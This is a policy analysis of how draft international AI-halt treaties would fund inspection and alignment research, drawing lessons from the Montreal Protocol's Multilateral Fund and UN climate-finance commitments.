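For many countries, dues would probably cost less than meeting the treaty's other obligations. Under both drafts, each party must create or empower a national agency that keeps in touch with researchers working close to the banned fields and penalises violations. Article IX of the book draft imposes this duty but provides no funding for it. Each party must also move its larger chip clusters into declared facilities within 120 days and update a register of them every 90 days.

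Some owners would want compensation. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could buy the chips or offer cheap electricity to owners who move their chips to a monitored site. At the 2025 price, a cluster of 1,000 H100s would cost a government about $31 million. In the United States, the Constitution would require compensation for any chips the government seized.

Poorer parties have no guaranteed help with these costs. The book draft invites voluntary contributions for capacity-building, including test beds, shared good practice and beneficial uses of safe AI. The articles of the November draft contain no such provision. A country may ask for outside help in finding its chips, but nobody has to provide it. The main incentive to join is access to AI chips, which parties could buy from one another fairly freely but would usually refuse to sell to non-parties. The burden would be heavier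 for a middle-income country with a growing AI industry and few officials who understand it than for a country with no large data centres, which would have little to find or move.

### What the drafts provide for research

Both drafts require parties to support research only on verification. The central body leads work on better ways to monitor chips, and parties "will support these efforts", with the details left to an annex. Support could mean cash, engineers or access to chips, so nobody can calculate what a party must contribute until someone writes the annex.

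This research might pay for itself by reducing the number of inspections. Inspectors currently need physical access to the chips. Scher and colleagues think that secure monitoring devices on the chips might take another two to five years to develop. The devices could allow remote monitoring and let owners use their chips for a wider range of permitted work.

Neither draft has a clause requiring states to fund alignment and interpretability research. The book draft lets states contribute voluntarily, and the November draft drops the sentence on voluntary contributions. The Technical Body would start with seven divisions, for tasks such as tracking chips and controlling research, and none would work on alignment. Its Director-General may create new divisions, so the body could add one for alignment without amending the agreement if every Council member approved the money.

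The November paper mentions research funding in its appendices. One lists steps that governments could take now, such as funding research on model evaluations and safety measures. Another describes a staged path to the agreement, in which the United States and China first set aside resources for international safety research and later join other countries in investing in shared research infrastructure. Once the halt is in force, "the world directs capacity" towards alignment and other obstacles to safe superintelligence. Scher and colleagues call this path a hypothetical scenario and do not recommend it as a plan. They do not identify who would pay during the halt. In MIRI's 2026 summary, the United States and China invest in safety and verification research before they conclude the agreement, again with no stated sum or duty to pay.

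The research bans could hinder funding for safer alternatives. Article VIII of the book draft forbids parties to fund banned research, and its list of restricted fields includes kinds of AI other than machine learning. A scientist trying to replace today's opaque models with something easier to understand might be working in a restricted field. A donor would then have to wait for the agency to decide whether to monitor the project or ban it.

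The November draft is narrower, restricting only research that would bring superintelligence materially closer or undermine verification. It encourages AI for specific uses such as medical diagnosis, and the Technical Body may make exceptions for safety evaluations. Even so, a treaty fund for safer alternatives would need a quick way to clear projects, or its grants could go unspent.

### The 2023 compute cap and the Conditional AI Safety Treaty

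*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) leaves more to later negotiations. The draft also bans training above 10^24 FLOP. Each state would agree to build the infrastructure needed to enforce the treaty, report its large concentrations of chips and test emergency plans for stopping a dangerous training run. Each would presumably pay for its own share of this work, though these articles do not mention money.

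The parties would also have to negotiate in good faith to create an international agency, but the article on the agency does not specify who would fund it. Because the duty to negotiate is an obligation of conduct, a state could negotiate sincerely for ten years, never agree to a budget and still comply with the treaty.

The agency that Miotti and Wasil propose would carry out inspections and study very powerful AI systems to learn how to control them. It could lift the cap once it had compelling evidence that it could build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence safely. This mandate would give it a strong claim to a research budget. But it would also be judging its own results, which might worry governments that wanted the cap to stay.

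Scholefield and colleagues proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty in 2025 that would set up a system of audits, but their recommendations do not cover who would pay for it. Governments would presumably fund their own AI safety institutes. Accredited private firms could audit a developer's security and management, paid by either the developer or the state. Cloud companies would have to report how much computing power their customers use, and would probably pay for the reporting themselves.

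The recommendations also contain no fund for countries without an institute, although the paper's review mentions another group's suggestion of regional institutes to support them. Scholefield and colleagues expect industry, universities and the institutes to do the remaining research, including better evaluations and ways to verify what chips are doing, but the treaty would not oblige anyone to fund it.

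### Whether to fund enforcement or research first

The case for paying inspectors first is that a halt works only if governments can check it. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China to suspect each other of hiding chips, and warn that this suspicion could undermine the whole agreement. Even an excellent alignment programme would be of little use if a secret project built superintelligence first.

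Inspection also has to start immediately. Under the timetable in the November paper, authorities would monitor clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents from the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. If governments delayed funding the inspectors until the third year, a country could hide many chips before then. A similar delay in funding alignment research would make the halt longer but would not by itself break it.

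Inspection gets more expensive if governments wait. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 1,000 chips to train today would take about 37 in three years, and inspectors would have to search for much smaller clusters. This is why both drafts restrict research on algorithms as well as the use of chips.

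The November draft also focuses on the training of new models, because in August 2025 existing models did not seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. Models have since become far better at research, so inspectors would now probably have to monitor how people use existing models too. That is harder than monitoring training and would raise the cost of inspection.

Critics could object that inspection can maintain a halt but cannot make it safe to end. The November agreement has no expiry date. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once alignment researchers had a years-long record of success and experts agreed that their methods worked. Other possible conditions include strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored project to develop the technology. Someone has to pay for this alignment research, and each state has a reason to leave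 the expense to others. Companies might also cut their own alignment research, since a firm that cannot train a more capable model has less commercial reason to learn how to control one.

A shorter halt could save money and lower the risk of failure. Suppose inspection costs $500 million a year and the halt lasts 20 years, or $10 billion in total. If spending an extra $100 million a year on alignment research shortened the halt to 15 years, the total would be $9 billion. If the halt also had a 3% chance of collapsing each year, shortening it would cut the chance of collapse before its planned end from 46% to 37%. These numbers are invented, and $100 million a year might not shorten the halt at all. But the possible gain is large enough that leaving this research to voluntary donations looks like a mistake.

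Research money could also help the inspectors. Scholefield and colleagues cite an argument by Wasil and others that joint research projects may attract technical experts to the institutions that oversee an agreement. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a halt could put AI experts out of work, and they estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff. They cite the International Science and Technology Center, which kept Soviet nuclear researchers in peaceful jobs, as a precedent for offering such people incentives. Neither MIRI draft obliges anyone to pay these experts to work on alignment. Paying all 5,000, at an assumed $200,000 each, would cost $1 billion a year, twice the inspection budget in the example.

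Scher and colleagues do not answer the funding objection directly. They argue that alignment is probably a hard problem and that a long pause would give people time to work on it carefully. This supports a long halt but leaves open who would pay for the work. They also doubt that AI could do the research fast enough for a short pause to suffice, because early human-level systems might be unable to solve the problem or might not be trustworthy. If they are right, research during the halt would depend on humans for many years, and a reliable way to pay them would matter even more.

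Their commentary suggests a partial reply. They expect governments to spread the plan over several agreements, as happened with nuclear weapons, so a separate treaty could fund research. Separate funding would protect the inspectors' pay, because under the consensus rule a dispute over a research programme could hold up a shared budget. But governments might never negotiate the research treaty once the halt was in place and their alarm had faded.

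It would be safer for the first treaty to require funding for both inspection and research, with separate budgets and separate votes. A research contribution equal to 10% of the $500 million inspection budget would raise $50 million a year. Under the UN scale of assessments, the United States would owe $11 million of that and China $10 million. If the two countries split the full amount equally, each would owe $25 million.

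## The Montreal Protocol: a fund for compliance and for substitutes

The draft AI treaties leave most compliance costs to each party. Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, richer countries pay many of poorer countries' compliance costs. The treaty limits the production and use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers once put in refrigerators, foams and spray cans, and several related families of chemicals. Developing countries had ten more years than rich ones to meet the first limits, but China and India still would not join without financial help. In the London Amendment of 1990, the parties created the Multilateral Fund to provide that help.

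The Multilateral Fund reports that its first budget, for 1991 to 1993, was $160 million. The parties had agreed to add up to $80 million if China and India joined, and both soon did. This is probably why the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund* (2026) puts the starting sum at $240 million. By December 2025 the Fund had approved $4.38 billion for 10,363 projects in 144 developing countries.

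### From estimate to grant

The parties replenish the Fund every three years, starting from an estimate of need by the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, their expert advisory group. The estimate for 2027 to 2029 covers two families of chemicals. Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) were an early replacement for CFCs that does less damage to ozone. Developing countries must cut them by 97.5% by January 2030. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) do not harm ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases, so the parties added them to the treaty in the Kigali Amendment of 2016. Most developing countries must cut HFCs by 10% by 2029.

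For factories, the panel works out how much of each chemical a country still has to give up and multiplies this by a cost per kilogram, which varies by industry. It then subtracts 15%, because the Fund does not pay for any share of a factory owned by a company from a donor country. In May 2026 the panel estimated $451 million to $573 million for HCFCs and $702 million to $1,053 million for HFCs. National ozone offices and the running costs of the Fund and its agencies added $129 million, for a total of $1.28 billion to $1.76 billion.

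Governments question these figures at a summer meeting, ask for more analysis, and settle the budget in the autumn. In 2023 they delegated the negotiations to 12 donor and 12 recipient governments, which met in private, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *35th Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (2023).

The parties then divide the new money among the donors in proportion to their UN rates, with no share above 22%. Because China, India and Brazil are not donors, the donors pay more than their UN rates. Germany's UN rate was 6.1%, but its share of the new contributions for 2024 to 2026 is 10.4%, or $18.1 million a year, according to the table in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXV/1*. The United States owes $38.5 million a year. In 2023 it proposed reclassifying China as a developed country, and China objected. Reclassification would have made China ineligible for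 grants and required it to contribute about $34 million a year at the UN rates of the time.

An Executive Committee of seven donors and seven recipients decides which projects to fund. It prefers consensus, but it can approve a project with ten votes if at least four come from each side. No single government can therefore block a grant, whereas the United States or China could block the whole budget under MIRI's November draft. UN agencies and the World Bank carry out most of the projects. At its meeting in June 2026, the committee approved 149 projects and activities worth $111.3 million, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Landmark decisions define the 98th meeting of the Executive Committee* (2026).

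### The incremental cost of converting one factory

Article 10 of the treaty requires the Fund to meet "all agreed incremental costs" of compliance. The Executive Committee decides how much of a project's cost counts as extra.

Suppose a factory makes 500,000 refrigerators a year and wants to replace the HFC in them with isobutane, a gas that barely warms the climate but catches fire easily. Each refrigerator contains 120 grams of HFC, so the factory would stop using 60,000 kilograms of HFC a year. The amounts in the table are invented.

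| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Charging machines, ventilation and gas alarms | $900,000 |
| Training and safety tests | $100,000 |
| Replacement of an old machine, due anyway | −$150,000 |
| Dearer compressors and electrical parts, for one year | $300,000 |
| Cheaper refrigerant, for one year | −$200,000 |
| **Incremental cost** | **$950,000** |
| Ceiling of $14 per kilogram | $840,000 |
| **Grant, if a donor-country company owns 20%** | **$672,000** |

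The capital cost is $1 million, but the factory would have spent $150,000 of that on a new machine anyway. Parts add 60 cents to the cost of each refrigerator and isobutane saves 40 cents, so running costs rise by $100,000 a year, and the committee agrees to cover one year. The eligible cost is nearly $16 per kilogram, above the ceiling. (The actual ceiling for refrigerator factories giving up CFCs was $13.76.) After the deduction for foreign ownership, the factory must pay $328,000 of the initial $1 million itself, along with any higher running costs.

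Savings can reduce the grant. If isobutane saved 70 cents per refrigerator, running costs would fall by $50,000 a year. The incremental cost would then be $800,000 and the grant $640,000. This gives a factory owner a reason to exaggerate costs and understate savings. The Fund therefore needs staff who know the price of equipment such as charging machines.

The Fund also excludes factory capacity installed after a cut-off date, which for HFCs is 1 January 2020 in most developing countries. Without that rule, a company could build a production line for the old chemical to collect a grant for converting it. An AI treaty that compensated the owners of chips would need a similar date, preferably one before the talks began.

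Loans can sometimes replace grants. At the June 2026 meeting the committee approved revolving funds of $21.9 million for Thailand and $22.3 million for Colombia, Ghana and Jordan together. Borrowers use the money to install more efficient cooling equipment, and their repayments finance the next round of loans. This works for projects that cut electricity bills, because borrowers can repay the loans from the savings, but a country that set up an AI inspectorate would have no such savings.

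### Duties that depend on support

Developing countries wanted protection in case the donors did not pay. Under Article 5, paragraph 5, their capacity to comply "will depend upon the effective implementation of the financial co-operation" in Article 10, and on the transfer of technology. This makes their limits a kind of conditional obligation, which a party must meet only once it has received the promised support.

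The condition does not automatically release a country from its obligations when money is missing. The country must first take all practicable steps to comply. If it still cannot comply because support was inadequate, it may notify the treaty's secretariat, and the parties decide what to do at their next meeting. Nobody can start the non-compliance procedure against the country in the few months before that decision. Donors take part in the decision, so they help judge whether they gave enough.

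An AI treaty could safely make some duties depend on funding in this way. If promised money for a national regulator did not arrive, the parties could extend the deadline for setting it up. Treating a ban on training superintelligence the same way would be reckless, because one donor's late payment could give a country grounds to start training it. Refraining from a training run that nobody in the country has begun also costs a government very little, so there would be little incremental cost to pay.

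### The budget agreed in Kigali

In November 2026 the parties met in Kigali and agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029. According to the Ozone Secretariat, $360 million of this is new and $335 million is carried over. The table compares this with earlier budgets.

| Period | New contributions | Carry-over and interest | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994–1996 | $455 million | $55 million | $510 million |
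| 2018–2020 | $500 million | $40 million | $540 million |
| 2021–2023 | $475 million | $65 million | $540 million |
| 2024–2026 | $525.6 million | $439.4 million | $965 million |
| 2027–2029 | $360 million | $335 million | $695 million |

By the Kigali meeting, the panel had revised its estimate of the funding needed to between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion, according to allAfrica's *Kigali Amendment Faces Crucial Test As Countries Negotiate Funding* (2026). The budget is 57% of the lower figure and 41% of the higher one. New contributions are almost a third lower than in the previous period and the lowest since 1991–1993, even before adjusting for inflation.

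EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026) reported that many delegates said the $695 million replenishment does not fully reflect what countries will need. Countries that use little of the controlled chemicals have particular reason to worry, because training technicians and running a licensing system cost nearly as much for a few thousand air conditioners as for many more. The Ozone Secretariat's *Suggestions for additional analysis in a supplementary report on the MLF replenishment* includes a request for the panel to calculate how far short these countries would fall when they have to cut HFCs by 30%.

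Donors thought the panel's estimates were too high. At the July talks, covered in the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *48th Meeting of the Open-ended Working Group* (2026), Australia and the United States argued that the previous budget had far exceeded developing countries' needs. Canada, Japan and the EU joined the United States in asking the panel to base its estimates on what countries actually consume rather than the maximum the treaty allows. China, Indonesia, Türkiye and Lebanon wanted a budget that matched the needs the panel had identified.

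The unspent money supports the donors' case. For 2024 to 2026 the parties budgeted nearly all of the $1 billion the panel had estimated, and told the Executive Committee to commit the full budget by the end of 2026 if possible. In December 2025 the environmental campaign group EIA was still urging the committee to use the "plenty of budget left" (EIA 2025). If the whole $335 million comes from that period's budget, the committee committed only about $630 million, slightly less than it will now have.

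But a fund can have money left over because projects are slow to start, even when countries need the help. Most national HFC plans are still at an early stage, and the deadlines for both HFCs and HCFCs fall at the end of the new budget period, when spending ought to be rising. The $695 million is probably enough if the Fund keeps spending at its recent pace, but probably too little if slow projects have kept spending below what countries need.

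The next replenishment could be harder. If the Fund spends the whole $695 million, donors will have to raise their new contributions by 93% to keep the 2030 to 2032 budget from shrinking. The panel estimates that developing countries will need $1.1 billion to $1.3 billion in those years. Donors have used the carry-over to postpone an argument about money until the year HCFCs are due to be phased out.

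### When donors do not pay

Donors have paid most of what they promised. From 1991 to the end of 2025 they promised roughly $5 billion in new contributions, and the Fund could not have approved $4.38 billion of projects without receiving most of it.

Donors paid less reliably in the Fund's early years. In 1996 they still owed $151 million, or 22% of all contributions since the Fund began, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Note on the status of the Multilateral Fund*. More than half of this was for 1996 itself, and some of it was merely late. But officials expected to collect only $1.4 million of the $64.7 million owed from earlier years. Former communist countries, many of them in deep recession, owed $11.6 million of the 1996 contributions. France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United Kingdom disputed another $8.1 million.

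Russia has gone further and denied that it owes anything. In 2023 it told the other parties that it regarded contributions as voluntary. Belarus, Kazakhstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan said the same. Russia asked the parties to delete a paragraph of the budget decision that noted unpaid contributions from this group. Canada, the United States, the EU and Japan objected, but the parties agreed to remove the paragraph so that they could adopt the budget.

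The treaty's wording leaves room for this dispute. Article 10 provides that the Fund "shall be financed by contributions" from the richer parties on the basis of the UN scale, and that other parties "shall be encouraged" to contribute. The contrast implies that the richer parties must pay. But the article never states that each of them must pay its share by a certain date, though one more sentence could have done so.

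A donor that does not pay is charged no interest and keeps its vote, which it could lose at the UN. The non-compliance procedure could in principle apply to donors, since it covers the whole treaty, but the parties have used it for countries that exceed their limits or fail to report data. In practice, when a donor does not pay, the committee has less to spend, and the loss falls on developing countries.

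The Fund depends most on the United States, which owes $115.6 million for 2024 to 2026 and needs Congress to approve the money each year. If the United States were still assessed 22% of contributions for 2027 to 2029 but paid nothing, the Fund would lose $79 million, or 11% of its budget. The loss would be 22% if the whole budget came from new contributions, but part of the budget comes from money carried over from earlier years. Carried-over money doesn't always offer this protection, because it can include unpaid contributions, as the $429 million carried into the 2024 budget did.

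### When recipients miss their limits

When a country exceeds its limits, the parties usually respond by helping it. An Implementation Committee of ten governments, two from each of five regions, asks what went wrong and works out a plan for returning to compliance. The parties' list of possible measures starts with technical and financial assistance, followed by formal cautions and then suspension of rights under the treaty, including trade in the chemicals and access to the Fund.

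The Executive Committee can act sooner because it pays large grants in instalments. A country signs an agreement that limits its consumption each year, and independent verifiers check that consumption before the next payment. If the country exceeds a limit, the committee can delay the payment or reduce it by a set amount for each excess kilogram. Under an HCFC plan, it holds back the last tenth of the funding for refrigerator and air-conditioner repair until the final year.

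In 1999 the committee agreed to pay China $150 million in this way to close its CFC factories by 2010. An AI treaty could pay a company or government to shut down a data centre on the same terms. The yearly payments would have to be large enough that the recipient would lose more by forfeiting them than it would gain by reopening the data centre.

The parties suspended a country's trade rights for the first time in November 2025, when they barred North Korea from trading HCFCs with other parties. The case was a poor test of financial pressure because UN sanctions have banned most exports of industrial machinery to North Korea since 2017, so the Fund could hardly have equipped its factories however much the donors paid. At the same meeting, the parties failed to agree on who should sit on the Implementation Committee, and they did not settle its membership until July 2026. Eight months would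 be too long for an AI treaty to leave its compliance committee incomplete.

### Who paid to invent the substitutes

Private companies paid most of the cost of inventing substitutes. DuPont and ICI, two of the largest makers of CFCs, developed processes for manufacturing HFC-134a, which became the standard refrigerant in new refrigerators and cars. Several chemical companies shared the cost of testing the new compounds for toxicity. In 1988 AT&T and a small firm called Petroferm announced a circuit-board cleaner based on a chemical found in orange peel. Greenpeace paid for prototypes of a refrigerator using propane and isobutane in 1992, and the East German manufacturer Foron began selling it the following year. Nobody patented the design, so other manufacturers could copy it.

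The treaty encouraged the development of substitutes mainly by creating a market for them. Once governments had agreed to limit CFCs, chemical companies knew their customers would need replacements, which the companies could patent and sell. They did not need research grants from the Fund, which did not exist until most of this work was under way.

The Fund paid for the adoption of substitutes. In rich countries, companies and their customers paid to convert factories. In developing countries, the Fund covered much of the cost, including patents, royalties and the research needed to adapt a technology to local conditions. Some of this money reached the inventors, but only once they had a product to sell. This arrangement also left recipients dependent on patent holders, and some Indian and South Korean companies had trouble licensing HFC-134a at a price they could afford.

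The Montreal Protocol is good evidence that governments can pay to spread a safer technology, but very little evidence that a treaty fund can develop one. This distinction is easy to miss because the treaty is so often cited as a success of international funding.

### How much of the phase-out the Fund achieved

The world has phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat. The Fund was not responsible for most of that reduction, because rich countries used the great majority of CFCs in the 1980s and paid for their own conversion.

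Developing countries had reasons besides the Fund's grants to stop using CFCs. The treaty banned trade in the controlled chemicals with countries that had not joined. CFCs became scarcer as Western factories closed, and multinational companies wanted suppliers that did not use them. Some factories would have converted without a grant, though probably later. The Fund's clearest effect was on membership, since China and India had made funding a condition of joining and joined once it was offered. It also paid for national ozone offices, without which many small countries would have had nobody to issue import licences.

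The evidence on HFCs is weaker still. The Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that production and consumption in developing countries began to fall in 2023, but the Fund had barely started work on HFCs by then. Its first-stage HFC plans cover 91 countries but total only $174.5 million, and few are far advanced. Part of the fall may also be an accounting effect. Most countries' limits depend on how much they used from 2020 to 2022, so importers had a reason to stock up in those years and buy less afterwards.

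The reported figures can also be wrong. In 2018 scientists found that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, were rising, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China, where the Fund had paid for the phase-out. Measurements of HFC-23, a very strong greenhouse gas that factories release as a by-product, still do not match what governments report. In June 2026 the committee set aside $9.25 million, equal to 1.3% of the new budget, for pilot projects to monitor the air in more regions. An AI treaty would have to spend a far larger share on checking, because a hidden training run leaves nothing in the atmosphere for other countries to measure.

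### When no safe substitute exists

The ozone negotiators had advantages that AI negotiators lack. Chemists already knew of compounds that might work and had accepted ways to test whether each one would cool a refrigerator, poison workers or reach the ozone layer. Even so, choosing HFCs as substitutes was a serious mistake, because they solved the ozone problem but added to global warming. The Fund is now paying countries to replace them.

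There is no accepted test for whether a superintelligent system is safe. A company that spent heavily on a safer design could not be sure that inspectors would let it sell the design, so a ban would create a weaker incentive to invent than the limits on CFCs did. Governments could strengthen that incentive by publishing in advance what evidence they would accept, if researchers could agree on it. Until then, public money would have to pay for much more of the development of safer designs than it did for refrigerants.

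Substitutes are easier to find for some uses than for others. The parties to the Montreal Protocol replaced CFCs one use at a time and let makers of asthma inhalers keep using them for years, until replacements had passed medical tests. An AI treaty could similarly promote specialised systems for jobs such as medical diagnosis, and a fund could cover the extra cost to poorer countries of adopting them. That would satisfy many people who want advanced AI, though not those who want a machine that outperforms every human scientist.

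Halon 1301, a fire-extinguishing gas used on aircraft, is the closest parallel to an AI treaty that takes effect before a safer alternative exists. Rich countries stopped making it in 1994 without waiting for a replacement and left airlines to recycle old stocks. Airlines still depend on it, and the parties to the Protocol were discussing its use again in July 2026. Stopping the training of stronger AI models while people continue to use existing ones would be a similar approach, but a less secure one, because anyone with the files can copy a model for almost nothing, and existing models can help with research on stronger ones.

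The incremental-cost formula would still work for compliance. An official could calculate the cost of moving a chip cluster to a monitored site and subtract the rent that the owner would have paid anyway. Claims for idle chips would be more contentious. The ozone parties' list of eligible costs includes the "enforced idleness" of chemical plants, and a government could cite it to claim for chips switched off under the treaty. Ten thousand H100s cost about $310 million at the 2025 price, so one claim for that amount would use up nearly half of the ozone fund's latest three-year budget.

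The formula cannot set a research budget, because nobody can calculate the extra cost of adopting a system that does not exist. Treaty drafters would have to choose a sum for research themselves. They could also agree in advance on how donors would share the later cost of adoption, and collect that money only after independent testers had accepted a substitute.

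## Climate treaties: a duty to finance without fixed shares

Each donor to the ozone fund owes a known share of an agreed budget. The UN's climate treaties require mostly the same governments to pay for a task that costs hundreds of times as much, but neither treaty sets how much each must pay.

### What the two treaties require

Article 4.3 of the 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change requires the developed countries listed in Annex II to help developing countries pay for reporting their emissions and for measures to limit them. The money must be new and additional, but the article does not define what it must be additional to. It mentions sharing the burden among donors but does not set their shares. Article 4.4 requires the same countries to help especially vulnerable states with the costs of adapting to climate change.

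Under Article 9 of the 2015 Paris Agreement, developed countries "shall provide financial resources to assist developing country Parties" in cutting emissions and adapting to climate change, "in continuation of their existing obligations under the Convention". The International Court of Justice reads that last phrase as restating their duty under the 1992 climate convention.

The rest of Article 9 is softer. Other countries may contribute voluntarily, and developed countries should take the lead in "mobilising" finance, which can include private investment that public money attracts. Developing countries therefore base their claims on the article's first paragraph, while donors prefer to discuss the whole article.

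The treaties are also vague about who must pay. The Paris Agreement defines neither "developed" nor "developing", according to the OECD's *Climate Finance Provided and Mobilised by Developed Countries in 2013‑2024*. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, compiles the official figures at the donors' request. In its own count, it treats the Annex II countries, all EU members, Liechtenstein and Monaco as developed. Bulgaria is therefore a provider, while Singapore, Qatar and Saudi Arabia count as developing. Western governments have pushed for China and Saudi Arabia to contribute, Free Malaysia Today's *Rich nations topped US$100bil climate finance goal again in 2023, 2024* (2026) reported.

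### The $100 billion promise

At the 2009 Copenhagen climate conference, developed countries promised to mobilise $100 billion a year for developing countries by 2020. The parties later extended the goal to 2025. The official totals since 2020 are below. The last three come from the OECD's *Developed countries exceed USD 100 billion climate finance goal* (2026).

| Year | Official total | Compared with the goal |
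|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $83.3 billion | $16.7 billion short |
| 2021 | $89.6 billion | $10.4 billion short |
| 2022 | $115.9 billion | $15.9 billion over |
| 2023 | $132.8 billion | $32.8 billion over |
| 2024 | $136.7 billion | $36.7 billion over |

Donors first met the goal in 2022, two years late. They fell short by a combined $27 billion in 2020 and 2021, but no donor was responsible for a specific part of that shortfall because the goal did not set individual shares.

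The goal also became easier to reach each year because it was not adjusted for inflation. US consumer prices rose by about 46% between 2009, when governments made the promise, and 2024, so the $136.7 billion of 2024 was worth roughly $93 billion in 2009 dollars.

The totals include more than payments from governments. In 2024, public finance came to $101.6 billion, which covers direct spending by donor governments and their share of lending by development banks such as the World Bank. Another $30.5 billion was private investment that the public money attracted, and $4.6 billion was export credits, which help a donor's companies sell abroad. Public money made up about 80% of the 2022 total, so without the private investment and export credits, donors would have missed the goal that year too.

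A collective goal also leaves donors free to choose where the money goes. Low-income countries received $9.6 billion in 2024, or 7% of the total, according to the OECD. Only a quarter went on adaptation, which many of the poorest countries most want to fund. A sea wall produces no revenue to repay a loan, unlike a solar farm in a middle-income country, which can sell electricity.

### Why critics count less

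In *The Climate Finance Files*, Rivera, McNair and Haro Ruiz (2026) tried to find out how much of the money had arrived. Official figures mostly record commitments, which donors may take years to pay. The analysts, who work for the data arm of the anti-poverty campaign ONE, matched each commitment to the payments recorded against it.

The official climate finance figure for 2024 was $136.7 billion. Removing private investment and export credits leaves $101.6 billion. Of that, $11.9 billion did not appear in the providers' own project records, and another $29.2 billion was the amount by which donors' commitments exceeded their payments during the year. The remaining $60.4 billion, 44% of the official figure, could be traced as paid.

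The analysts estimate that about half of the final $29.2 billion will arrive later, because commitments have been growing and payments lag behind them, so the whole difference can't be counted as broken promises. Four development banks don't publish payments by project, so the count probably misses some money that did arrive, and the $60.4 billion is better read as a minimum.

#### One donor, three totals

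The value of a payment depends on its terms as well as on whether it arrives. Suppose a donor reports $150 million of climate finance. Of this, $100 million is a loan for a metro line, which the borrowing country repays in full after ten years at 2% interest. The other $50 million is grants, but $30 million of that goes to a rural roads programme that the donor already funded and has renamed "climate-resilient transport".

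If the borrower would have paid a commercial lender 6%, the loan saves it $4 million a year in interest. Ten years of those savings, discounted at 6%, are worth about $29 million today.

| How the donor counts | Total |
|---|---|
| Loan and grants at face value | $150 million |
| Loan at its value to the borrower, grants at face value | $79 million |
| The same, without the renamed roads programme | $49 million |

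If the loan had charged the full 6%, it would still have added $100 million under the first method but nothing under the second.

Loans made up 67% of public climate finance in 2024, or about $68 billion, and the official totals count them at face value. If all these loans had the terms in the example and the rest of the money were grants, the $101.6 billion of public finance would be worth about $54 billion. The $60.4 billion that Rivera and colleagues traced is fairly close to this by coincidence, since they were measuring late or missing payments and still counted loans in full. Making both corrections would give a lower total than either figure.

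Donors have a reasonable case for counting loans at face value. The lender has to find the whole $100 million, and the metro line might not exist without it. Face value measures how much money is available to build things, while the value to the borrower measures what the donor gave up. Both are useful, but when governments set the goal, they never specified which one they were promising.

Relabelling is harder to correct because nobody can observe what a donor would have spent otherwise. Most direct climate finance comes out of foreign aid budgets. Campaigners quoted in *New OECD figures show climate finance reaching $136.7bn in 2024*, published by the Indonesian environmental news site Hijauku, suspect that donors increasingly repackage shrinking aid as climate finance. A donor that moves $1 billion from health aid to its climate budget helps to meet the goal without spending any more.

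Many projects are also only partly about the climate. In one calculation, the French development research foundation FERDI's *Methodology database on international public finance for climate change* counts only 64% of a commitment related to adaptation. Rivera and colleagues found that a single high-speed railway in India accounted for more climate finance than all the off-grid solar power and mini-grids in developing countries. A railway may well cut emissions, but most governments would want one regardless of its effect on the climate.

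### The $300 billion goal

The parties replaced the $100 billion goal in November 2024. The new goal is at least $300 billion a year by 2035, with developed countries "taking the lead", as the OECD summarises it. The same decision calls on "all actors" to raise the total from every source to $1.3 trillion a year. It does not divide either sum among countries or set a target for any year before 2035.

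The new goal also has a looser counting rule. The OECD credited donors only with their own share of the development banks' lending. Its 2024 total of $136.7 billion left out $20.8 billion that it attributed to developing countries, which are also shareholders in the banks, and $6.6 billion of private investment attracted by that lending. Under the 2024 decision, parties intend to count all of it, which would have raised the 2024 total to $164 billion without any government paying more. Climate finance would then have to grow by 5.6% a year instead of 7.4% to reach $300 billion in 2035. OGN News reported that some developing countries complained that donors could meet the goal without raising their contributions much, and these figures partly support the complaint.

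Enforcing the goal also means waiting for data. The OECD does not expect to have figures for 2025 before 2027. With the same delay, governments would learn in 2037 whether they had met the 2035 target, and many of the ministers responsible would have left office by then.

Governments have so far promised little climate finance for the years after 2025. Donors usually pledge several years of spending at once, and most of their earlier pledges ran out that year. Gabbatiss (2026) reports in *Climate-finance pledges fall 70% as countries meet at COP31* that the pledges now in place average $11.7 billion a year, down from about $40 billion. Five countries have made new pledges. The United Kingdom is the only large donor among them, and it is halving its climate finance. Germany, France and Japan have not yet announced new pledges.

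A country that hasn't made a pledge may still pay. The EU and its member states provided €32.3 billion of public climate finance in 2025, according to the Council of the EU's *Council publishes 2025 international climate finance figures* (2026), and Germany or Japan may yet announce a large sum. But Rivera and colleagues point out that countries that provided 64% of direct climate finance in 2024 have since cut their aid budgets or plan to. Payments therefore seem likely to fall.

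### What the Antalya conference decided

The parties met in Antalya, Türkiye, from 9 to 22 November 2026 but failed to adopt the "Antalya pact", the conference's main political statement. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the EU, the UK and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected a text that had no clear references to curbing fossil fuels or scaling up finance. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), writing for the Third World Network, an advocacy group that generally sides with developing countries, put most of the blame on the EU in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*. They report that many developing countries would have accepted the pact despite its weakness on finance.

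The failed draft, the UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), put the needs that developing countries have costed in their own climate plans at $455 billion to $584 billion a year up to 2030. Even the lower figure is one and a half times the 2035 goal.

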